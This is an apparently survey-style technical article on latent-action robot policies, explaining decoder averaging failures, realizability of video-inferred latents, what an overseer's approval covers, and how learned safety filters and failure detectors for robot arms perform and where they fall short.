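Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right. A network that predicts a single path by minimising squared error will output the average, (−10 + 10)/2 = 0, and hit the obstacle. Adding a latent z can help, because negative values can stand for left and positive values for right. But a continuous decoder that outputs −10 for one latent and +10 for another must output 0 for some latent in between. If z is a single number with a standard normal prior, that latent may well be z = 0, the most probable value. The policy can therefore keep z within every limit set on it and still drive the arm into the obstacle.

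How much this matters depends on how abruptly the decoder switches sides. For example, if the decoder is φ(z) = 10 · tanh(kz) and the gripper hits the obstacle whenever it passes within 6 cm of the centre, 11% of random latents cause a collision at k = 5 and about 1% at k = 50. No finite k brings the figure to zero. A steeper decoder also makes the arm harder to control with a joystick, because a tiny movement of the stick can send it round the other side of the obstacle. The KL term makes the controls smoother but widens the range of latents that cause a collision.

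The policy can cause the same failure even if the decoder switches sides very sharply. If the demonstrations have latents of −1 and +1, a policy that predicts one latent by minimising squared error will output 0. A discrete codebook avoids this because it has no values between its entries. But many systems combine several entries for each step, and a policy can still choose a combination that never occurred in the recordings.

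### When the decoder fits badly

Many recent systems replace the VAE's decoder with a diffusion model or a flow, both of which turn random noise into an action. In a flow, a network supplies a velocity that carries the noise towards the action. During training, engineers draw noise z, take a recorded action a, and fit the velocity to the straight line between them:

xₜ = (1 − t)z + ta, with target velocity a − z

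The starting noise can then serve as the latent action, if a policy chooses it instead of drawing it at random. These latents are closest to the action-encoded kind, because the decoder learns from recorded robot actions. But they don't compress the action, because the noise has as many numbers as the action does. The decoder's outputs are therefore not limited to a low-dimensional surface the way a joystick decoder's are. A flow can also separate left from right much more sharply than a VAE usually does, but it is continuous, so a few latents can still decode to actions between the two.

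Under a normal prior, every latent has some positive density, however small. Telling a policy to stay inside the prior's support therefore excludes nothing. *ReFORM* (2026) solves this by drawing the noise from a bounded region and reflecting the policy's latents back when they reach the boundary. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the resulting guarantee. If Z is the region used in training and the policy's latents stay in a part of it, Z′, then

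φ(Z′, s) ⊆ φ(Z, s)

so the policy cannot produce an action that the decoder would not produce from ordinary noise. The reasoning is sound, but the guarantee is about the decoder's range and leaves open whether that range matches the data.

In *LASER*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) state the missing assumption that the decoder maps the prior's support into the support of the recorded behaviour. They warn that a poorly learned decoder may output actions outside the data and "defeat the purpose of latent-space RL", and that their method inherits any errors the decoder makes.

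A decoder can fit the data well on average and still make these errors. Suppose it sends 95% of random latents to demonstrated actions, in the right proportions, and the other 5% to actions outside the data. Its average log-likelihood on the data is only 0.05 below that of a perfect model (−ln 0.95), so training barely penalises the error. A policy that picked latents at random would take one of these stray actions one time in 20, but a policy trained to maximise value could end up choosing them nearly every time if the critic overrates them.

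The decoder can also be too narrow. Im and colleagues point out that if it fails to learn some group of demonstrated actions, no choice of latent can recover them. For example, if the decoder doesn't learn to pass on the left, a person cannot make the arm do so, even though half the demonstrations did.

*LASER* describes two problems that would remain even with a perfect decoder. The first is that agents in a small simulated world got stuck against a wall while staying in the support, because the critic had learned false peaks in value. An extra training term that rewarded more varied choices solved this. The second is that recordings may contain unsafe actions, which a policy can repeat without leaving the support. An overseer should therefore not assume that an action is safe because it is "in support", which means only that it resembles the data.

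### Outcomes the robot cannot produce

A video-inferred latent stands for a change in the scene, so it raises the further question of whether the robot can bring that change about. Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, define a measure called the realization error:

δ(s, z) = inf ‖I(s, s′) − z‖, over every state s′ that the robot can reach from s

The inverse model I encodes the result of each action the robot could take at s, and δ is the smallest distance between any of these codes and the requested latent z. Ki and colleagues call z realizable at s if δ is at most a chosen tolerance.

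They estimated the error in one simulated task, in which an arm moves a single cube. Nobody can try every action, so they ran a search instead. It started from sequences of actions known to work elsewhere or recorded in nearby states, and refined them over five rounds of 256 candidates. The tests produced these results:

- Latents had almost no error in the states they came from. When the researchers moved them to other states, 73% exceeded the threshold for failure.
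- Between two latents that were both realizable in the same state, the errors exceeded the threshold, so the set of realizable latents has gaps.
- For 95% of sampled outcomes, the search found at least two substantially different action sequences that led there.

Unlike the gap in the obstacle example, which was in the demonstrated actions, this gap seems to be in what the robot can do at all. But the evidence comes from finite searches on one simulated task, and failing to find a way to reach an outcome does not prove that it is impossible. When Ki and colleagues ran a much larger search, with 12 rounds of 1,024 candidates, the error fell from 4.12 to 3.51 for latents moved to other states and from 4.02 to 3.69 for latents in between. Both errors stayed slightly above the threshold of 3.14.

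The 73% figure is less exact than it looks because of how Ki and colleagues set the threshold. They placed it halfway between the error that 90% of latents stayed below in their own states, when the search did not start from the known answer, and the error that 90% of moved latents exceeded. Since 27% of the moved latents fell below the threshold, the second error was probably below it too, which puts the first above it. If so, at least 10% of the latents tested in their own states, which the robot could certainly realize, also exceeded the threshold. The result supports the claim that realizability depends on the state, but the true share of unrealizable latents could be well below 73%.

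The 95% figure is more reliable because each success is a proof. It covers 96 outcomes, eight from each of 12 starting states. Two sequences counted as reaching the same outcome only if their results were closer together than 99% of sampled pairs, and they counted as different only if they were farther apart than 40% of sampled pairs.

### When an improvement in latent space carries over

Because of these gaps, a policy can score better in latent space and do worse on the robot. Ki and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under the following conditions:

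- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- In each recorded state, each latent corresponds to exactly one next state.
- The policy starts in recorded states and picks only latents recorded in its current state.
- An ideal decoder chooses among the actions that, according to the recordings, led from that state to that next state.

The expected reward computed from the recorded latents then equals the expected reward on the robot, so every improvement in the first also holds on the robot. The conditions resemble the premises behind PLAS but are much stricter. A policy that met them exactly could do little except replay the recordings, because recordings from a robot with continuous joint angles rarely contain two different actions in the same state. A useful policy has to generalise between similar states, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

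A separate bound deals with imperfect execution. Leaving out the error of the forward model, it says

|J_latent − J_robot| ≤ K · Σ γᵗ E[δ(sₜ, zₜ) + ε(sₜ, zₜ)]

J is the expected total reward, γ discounts later steps, and K is a constant that depends on how sharply rewards and predictions change. The error δ arises because the policy picked a latent that the robot can't realize, while ε is the error the decoder adds by missing the closest achievable result. A better decoder can reduce ε but not δ. The bound assumes that rewards vary smoothly, but these tasks have all-or-nothing rewards, so Ki and colleagues treat it as a qualitative guide.

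In their other theorem, Ki and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the states before and after an action, the best latent policy decodes to the best policy available among the recorded actions. Without that condition, the latent policy can lose reward. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state, but one earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. Both share a latent, and if they were equally common in the recordings, the ideal decoder picks each half the time. The best latent policy therefore earns 0.5, while a policy that chose actions directly could earn 1.

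A reward for reaching a goal meets this condition, but a penalty for using too much force may not if the next state doesn't show how much force was used. Safety rules often concern how a robot does something, and such a latent can lose that information.

### Filtering recorded latents instead of maximising value

These results led Ki and colleagues to develop LAPIS. Its critic scores only latents that occurred in the recordings, and a filter keeps those with high scores. A flow policy then learns to imitate them. Because a flow can represent several separate groups of latents, the policy doesn't have to average left and right. The researchers compared the two parts of the method on three simulated tasks, with action labels on 5% of the recordings. The scene task involves objects such as a drawer and a window, and in the maze task a legged robot must navigate to a goal.

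| How training improves the policy | Type of policy | Single cube | Scene | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise value | One output | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Maximise value | Flow | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Filter recorded latents | One output | 36% | 16% | 43% |
| Filter recorded latents | Flow | 62% | 29% | 49% |

The filter made the larger difference, and the flow helped only in combination with it. The easy explanation is that maximising value led the policy to latents the robot couldn't realize. Ki and colleagues tested this with a round-trip error. The policy picks a latent z, the robot carries out the decoded actions, and the inverse model encodes what happened:

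ρ = ‖I(s, s″) − z‖

Here s″ is the state the robot reached. The round trip needs no search, but it can be computed only after the robot has moved, and it doesn't distinguish unrealizable latents from ordinary decoder mistakes. The researchers counted a step as a failure if its ρ exceeded that of 95% of recorded latents, so 5% of recorded latents fail by definition.

In the scene task, the latents failed 24.0% of the time under value maximisation and 12.6% under LAPIS, which fits the explanation. In the single-cube task, the failure rates were close, at 6.7% and 5.8%, yet the value-maximising flow policy succeeded in 5% of attempts and the LAPIS flow policy in 62%. Unrealizable latents can hardly explain a gap that large. The value-maximising policy probably chose changes that the robot could make but that did not help with the task, which is the older problem of a critic overrating some actions.

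The maze results give the explanation more support. As Ki and colleagues strengthened value maximisation in the maze, the latents moved away from the recorded ones, the round-trip error rose, and the success rate collapsed. The same algorithm had reached 95% success with real actions and full labels. It had far fewer labels in latent space, but LAPIS did much better with the same latents and decoder.

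Staying close to the data can also hurt performance. Another method, HIQL, reached 89% in the maze with the same latents, against 49% for LAPIS. Ki and colleagues think a less cautious approach works better on long routes. LAPIS does go a little beyond its filter, because at run time it exaggerates the difference between ordinary latents and high-value ones. Without that exaggeration, its success rate on the single cube was 53% instead of 62%.

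A better decoder or a codebook may not solve the problem. The theorem about improvement uses a decoder that receives the state, but with labels on 5% of the recordings, a decoder that received only z did better on the single cube, by 62% to 55%. With full labels, the decoder that received the state did better, by 74% to 54%. LAPIS also replaces each latent it generates with the nearest codebook entries before decoding, but leaving out this step barely changed the failure rates. A valid codebook entry can still represent an action that the robot can't perform from its current state.

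### What an approval covers

Suppose a robot shows an overseer a predicted picture in which a mug stands 5 cm further to the left, and waits for approval. The arm could push the mug with a fingertip or with the side of the gripper, and it could pass close to a glass or keep clear of it. If the scene looks the same at the end, all these motions can share one latent, so an overseer who approves the latent approves only the result, not how the arm moves to reach it.

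The decoder then selects the motion, possibly at random. In an example from Ki and colleagues, the recordings contain three cases in which one action led to a next state and five in which another action led to the same state. The ideal decoder selects these actions with probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8. An overseer who approves the same latent twice in the same state may therefore see two different motions. If the latent is unrealizable, the robot will end up in a different state from the one the overseer approved.

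The motions in the single-cube task probably did not differ much, because each sequence was short and the simulated objects and arm had to finish in nearly the same positions. More paths are possible when a latent covers a longer period. LAPIS limits this by carrying out only the first of three decoded actions before picking a new latent, but this creates another problem for the overseer, because the robot may abandon the approved result a third of the way there.

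Action-encoded latents specify the motion better than video-inferred latents do. Their training target is the action, so different motions tend to get different codes, and a deterministic decoder always produces the same motion from the same latent and context. With video-inferred latents, an overseer who wants to approve a motion has to see the decoded actions, and the robot has to carry out that exact sequence instead of sampling a new one.

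## Monitors that flag or block unsafe decoded actions

When a robot produces a new chunk of actions every 0.4 seconds, a person can't approve each one, so software has to decide when to alert the person or step in. Engineers build these monitors to check three different things: whether the decoder is unsure what the person meant, whether the situation is unlike the training data, and whether the action will lead to harm. Each can be true without the others. A clear, familiar command to lift an open bag of sweets by its closed end will still empty the bag onto the table. A new tablecloth may be unfamiliar to the robot but harmless. If a joystick push could mean either of two cups, the decoder is unsure, even if reaching for either cup would be safe.

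### Whether the decoder knows what the user meant

*Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents an alarm for uncertainty about what the user means. Its controller acts as a decoder, mapping a joystick input and the robot's state to seven joint velocities. It is closest to the action-encoded family because it learns from recorded robot actions, but those actions are labeled with joystick inputs instead of codes learned by an encoder.

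An ordinary decoder outputs one velocity for each joint and gives no sign of how wrong it might be. This one also outputs a low and a high estimate, which it learns by quantile regression. If a is the true velocity and q the high estimate, the loss is

0.95 · (a − q) if a is above q, and 0.05 · (q − a) if it is below

The loss penalizes an estimate that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so training raises q until only about 5% of the true velocities lie above it. Swapping the two penalties produces the low estimate, and about 90% of the true velocities should then lie between the low and high estimates.

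With a new user the share can be much lower, so the robot stretches the interval by a factor λ. Suppose the decoder outputs 0.10 radians per second, with estimates of 0.06 and 0.16. If λ is 1.5, the interval becomes 0.04 to 0.19. To choose λ, the robot looks back at how far it would have had to stretch each earlier interval to include the action the user intended, and picks a value that would have been enough for a share 1 − αₜ of them. After each step it adjusts αₜ:

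αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the intended action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the target miss rate of 0.1, and γ is the step size of 0.005. If αₜ starts at 0.1, a miss lowers it to 0.1 + 0.005 · (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955, which makes the next interval slightly wider. A hit raises it to 0.1005. It takes nine hits to offset one miss, so the miss rate settles at one in ten.

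Zhao and colleagues tested this on a grid world and on a seven-joint arm that reached for objects or grasped a cup. The table shows the share of intended actions that fell inside the interval, against a target of 90%.

| Test | Quantile regression alone | With the online update |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, demonstrators gripped it in two ways | 52.7% | 92.6% |
| Two goals, new user took direct paths | 82.1% | 91.9% |
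| Two goals, new user took roundabout paths | 68.8% | 90.2% |
| Cup, one imprecise demonstrator | 40.2% | 93.8% |
| One goal, one imprecise demonstrator | 99.4% | 89.0% |

Researchers acted as the new users in the first three tests. In a further test, three people new to this kind of control said which joystick input they would use for each movement. Quantile regression alone covered less than 10% of the intended actions. The update raised coverage, but it stayed below 90% on such short recordings.

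The alarm sounds when the interval is wider than a threshold that the researchers tuned for each task. In the cup test with an imprecise demonstrator, the decoder was less accurate when the alarm sounded, with an average error of 0.018 compared with 0.010 when it didn't.

However, the interval's width doesn't show why the decoder's output is uncertain. The interval widens both when past users gripped the cup in different ways and when one user moved imprecisely, and a robot should respond differently to the two cases. If people grip cups in two ways, it makes sense to ask the current user which grip they want. But the imprecise user was careless only in the open space on the way to the cup and precise at the handle, so the alarm sounded mostly where a small error would do no harm.

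### Why a good average does not protect a single motion

The online update comes with a guarantee that holds for any user, however unusual. After T steps, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

With the settings above, the bound is 181/T. After 100 steps it is 1.81, which is uninformative because the rate can't be more than 0.9 away from a target of 0.1. The bound falls to one percentage point after 18,100 steps, or about 20 minutes at 15 steps a second.

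The guarantee still allows many misses to happen in a row. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the decoder can miss 23 times in a row before αₜ drops below zero and the interval has to include every possible action. At 15 steps a second, that takes about a second and a half, long enough to tip over a glass. A useless method could also meet the guarantee by giving an interval that includes every action nine times out of ten and no actions the tenth time.

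The guarantee applies only to the interval. The alarm's threshold is tuned by hand, so there is no guarantee on how often the alarm misses an error. The update also requires data on what the user intended at each step. The experiments took this from recorded demonstrations, but someone using the joystick to eat dinner would have to supply it themselves, perhaps by correcting the robot.

### Predicting harm before it happens

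None of this stops a user from clearly commanding something harmful. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed a "latent safety filter" for that problem in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. "Latent" here refers to a latent state, a compressed description of camera and joint-sensor readings, not a latent action. The filter takes an executable action as input, so in principle it can check the output of any decoder.

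It has four parts. A world model turns the current observation into a latent state x and predicts the next one, x′ = f(x, a), for a proposed action a. A classifier ℓ(x), which learns from images that people have labelled, is negative if a failure such as a spill is visible. The safety value V(x) looks further ahead:

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max V(f(x, a))}, with the maximum over all actions a

Suppose a glass is sliding towards the edge of a table. Nothing has broken yet, so ℓ might be +0.6. If even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2, then V = min(0.6, −0.2) = −0.2, and the glass will fall whatever the robot does. The fourth part is a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest predicted value. The filter lets a proposed action through if V(x′) is above a small positive threshold, and otherwise carries out the fallback action.

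The safety value gives earlier warning than the classifier. In one simulated recording, a robot pushed two red blocks too hard while reaching for a green block between them. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Step 14 is still too late to save the blocks, so the filter has to check each action before the robot carries it out.

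Across 50 starting positions in this task, a red block fell in 36% of attempts without the filter and 20% with it, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. With an alternative that estimated the risk of failure, a red block fell in 28% of attempts at a loose threshold and 22% at a stricter one, but at the stricter threshold the robot failed to finish 70% of its attempts.

Nakamura and colleagues also had a real robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles. They trained a policy on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. On its own, the policy spilled sweets in 73% of 15 attempts, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 26%, and three of those four spills lost only a single sweet. The filter hardly affected a policy that already lifted the bag properly. It also stopped a person from pulling the bag up sharply by its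 closed end, while letting them move it gently from side to side.

The filter kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the world model had not learned how a stiffer bag moves.

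Such a filter replaces an action with one that the person at the controls didn't choose. This can make the robot harder to predict just when the person is most worried about what it will do. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that abrupt switches to the fallback can also spoil the task, and they argue for smooth corrections. Existing safety values don't suit smooth corrections, partly because they are learned only from the fallback policy's actions and so are inaccurate for the actions the filter would need to adjust.

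### When the world model predicts an impossible escape

A filter of this kind depends on the world model's predictions, which can make an unsafe action look safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car that has to avoid two regions. The training data contained no recordings of the car inside one of them. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot outside it, so the filter would have allowed the move.

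The predicted state looked perfectly normal, so checking whether it resembled the training data would not have revealed the mistake. Seo and colleagues check the step that leads to it instead. They train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and action. Where training data are plentiful the networks agree, and where data are missing they tend to differ. The measure of disagreement is

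u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because u excludes randomness that the networks agree on. If each network predicts a different, narrow range, u is large.

The filter then treats an uncertain step as a failure in its own right. It replaces the classifier's output with

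min{ℓ(x), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. Because the safety value builds on this number, the fallback policy also learns to avoid steps whose outcome the world model can't predict.

Seo and colleagues compared ways of measuring uncertainty in a test where the car's training data contained no failures. A false alarm is a safe state that the filter classified as unsafe, and a miss is an unsafe state that it classified as safe. The last column shows the share of drives from safe starting points in which the fallback policy kept the car safe.

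| Measure of uncertainty | False alarms | Misses | Drives kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, with randomness removed | 6.9% | 4.9% | 96.7% |
| Disagreement, randomness included | 11.2% | 2.8% | 93.8% |
| Largest predicted randomness | 21.5% | 11.9% | 79.0% |
| How common the state and action are in the data | 1.9% | 12.3% | 76.9% |
| How common the state alone is in the data | 0.7% | 43.8% | 64.0% |

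The last row shows how much the check misses if it ignores the action. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the best method's miss rate from 4.9% to 56.1%.

The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction, which picks a cut-off from held-out data. For the car, it guarantees with 95% probability that at least 95% of the steps in a new drive under familiar conditions will fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms but not misses, because nobody has a representative sample of situations that the robot has never encountered.

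On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the older filter and 8% with the new one, which intervened more than twice as often. In a simulated task of pulling a block from a stack, the failure rate was 41% with no filter, 30% with the older filter and 20% with the new one. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%.

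With a different policy in the same task, the older filter raised failures from 44% to 51%. The new filter cut them to 15%, but 28% of attempts went unfinished, compared with 4% without a filter, so some of the extra safety comes from finishing fewer attempts. For a robot that feeds someone, an unfinished attempt means a missed mouthful, which is usually better than a collision.

When even the fallback action is uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

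### Setting a limit with a picture

The filters described so far protect against failures that engineers chose before training. A user may want to add a rule later, such as keeping crumbs away from a laptop. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user do this by providing a picture of the outcome to avoid. The filter treats a latent state as a failure if it is similar enough to the picture's latent state. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the forbidden one, so the filter doesn't need retraining for each new rule.

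Raw similarity between latent states worked badly, because two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to safety. The researchers therefore trained a small extra network to make similarity reflect the positions of the relevant objects. In a simulated car task, the fallback policy kept the car safe in 92.4% of drives with this network and 83.6% without it. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle kept it safe in 90.8%, so the more flexible method was about as safe.

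Users can also control how far the robot stays from the forbidden outcome by labelling pairs of images as similar or not. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38 m when the labels treated positions within 0.3 m as similar, and 0.57 m when they used a threshold of 0.5 m. On a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, the filter adapted to a forbidden area between two others. None of three fixed filters recognised that area as unsafe.

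A picture is easier to provide than a formula, but it doesn't show which part of it matters. A photo of crumbs next to a laptop also shows the brush and the lighting. In these experiments, the extra network relied on object positions because the researchers had trained it on those. A user who meant "don't hold the brush like that" would get the wrong rule and might not notice. The filter also works only with images like those in the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses words instead of pictures for the same purpose.

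### Detecting that a policy is failing

For VLA policies and others that generate actions in chunks, some monitors look for signs that the policy itself is failing. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two such signs. The first is how far the policy's current internal features are from those it had on the training data, scaled by how much the features normally vary. The second is inconsistency between successive chunks. If one chunk specifies moving left during the next half-second and the following chunk specifies moving right over the same period, the policy is probably unreliable at that point. Neither check needs recordings of failures, and both use numbers the policy has already computed.

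A policy can also fail while acting consistently, for example by pressing steadily against the wrong side of a drawer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore pairs a consistency check with a vision-language model that watches video of the robot and judges whether the task is progressing. The consistency check can react as soon as there is a second chunk, but the vision-language model can detect a lack of progress only after the robot has gone some time without making any.

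*ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the motion in the camera images fits the motion of the joints. If the arm has moved but the picture hasn't changed, the camera feed has probably frozen. The system brought the robot to a safe stop in every trial with a frozen feed. When the images arrived late, it raised the task success rate by 9.8 percentage points. This test is narrower than looking for failure in general, which probably helps explain why the robot stopped safely in every frozen-feed trial.

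Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare failure detectors. A detector that raises an alarm only when a dropped cup hits the floor would classify every attempt correctly, but too late to prevent the failure. *VLA-FAIL* proposes a fairer score that rewards both accurate and early detection across all thresholds.

False alarms also add up over repeated checks. If a monitor checks a robot 300 times during a task and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, independently, 95% of faultless attempts will trigger at least one. Even with a low false-alarm rate per attempt, most alarms can be false. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 attempts fail, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A person who has to respond to each alarm may well start to ignore them, whereas an automatic pause of a second or two might be acceptable.

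### Whether a monitor shares the robot's blind spots

Many of these monitors rely on a learned latent space, often the one the robot itself uses. If that space leaves out something important, the monitor can't react to it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, turn this worry into a short proof. Suppose an encoder E gives two situations s and s′ the same latent state, and an action a is safe in s but harmful in s′. Any filter r that uses only the latent state and the action must then satisfy

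r(E(s), a) = r(E(s′), a)

so it is wrong in one of the two situations. A better classifier can't help, because the difference is already gone.

The researchers tested how much this matters with a simulated ball in a maze. A block stood in a random place, visible to the camera but not to the ball's motion sensors. They compared three filters: one that used the planner's latent state, one whose world model was also trained on safety labels, and one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set all three to accept about 2% of harmful actions.

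| | Planner's latent state | World model with safety labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions accepted, all causes | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Harmful actions accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached with the filter on | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The first row is misleadingly reassuring. The planner's latent state retained almost no information about the block, because the world model could predict its own next latent state well enough without it. In each of 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same action was safe in one scene and harmful in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so the missing information caused needless refusals as well as collisions.

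The separate encoder convincingly addresses the objection in this case. It distinguished the two scenes in 86% of the pairs, and the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter. The ball touched the walls in 6% of runs, compared with 1% or less with the other two filters, but those filters often stopped the ball. The evidence comes from one simulated maze, and an encoder trained on safety labels can keep only what matters for the hazards someone thought to label. The 2% limit also depends on the robot's actions resembling the random ones in the calibration data, and a planner's actions may not resemble them.

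A separate encoder can't recover what the sensors never recorded. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a vehicle that overheats if it stays on a hot patch of ground. With an ordinary camera, the overheating became visible only after the vehicle had left the patch, so the filter learned to stop the vehicle on the patch, where the images would never show a failure. When also trained on infrared images, the filter made the vehicle speed off the patch before it overheated.

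Different sensors and simple physical checks are therefore the best protection against a shared blind spot. *ActFovea* compares camera images with joint readings, so an error in one can show up as a mismatch with the other. A limit on joint speed needs no learned representation, although it can't distinguish a full glass from an empty one. By contrast, both checks in *VLA-FAIL* use the policy's own computations. If someone asks for the barbecue sauce and the policy reaches for the tomato sauce, the scene is familiar and the policy's plans are probably consistent, so both checks would probably miss the error. A separate model that compares the robot's behavior with the instruction is more likely to detect it.

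The proof also applies to monitors that read latent actions. If a safe motion and a dangerous one share the same latent action inferred from video, a monitor that receives only that latent and the current state must give both the same verdict. Like a human overseer, the monitor needs the decoded action to tell them apart.
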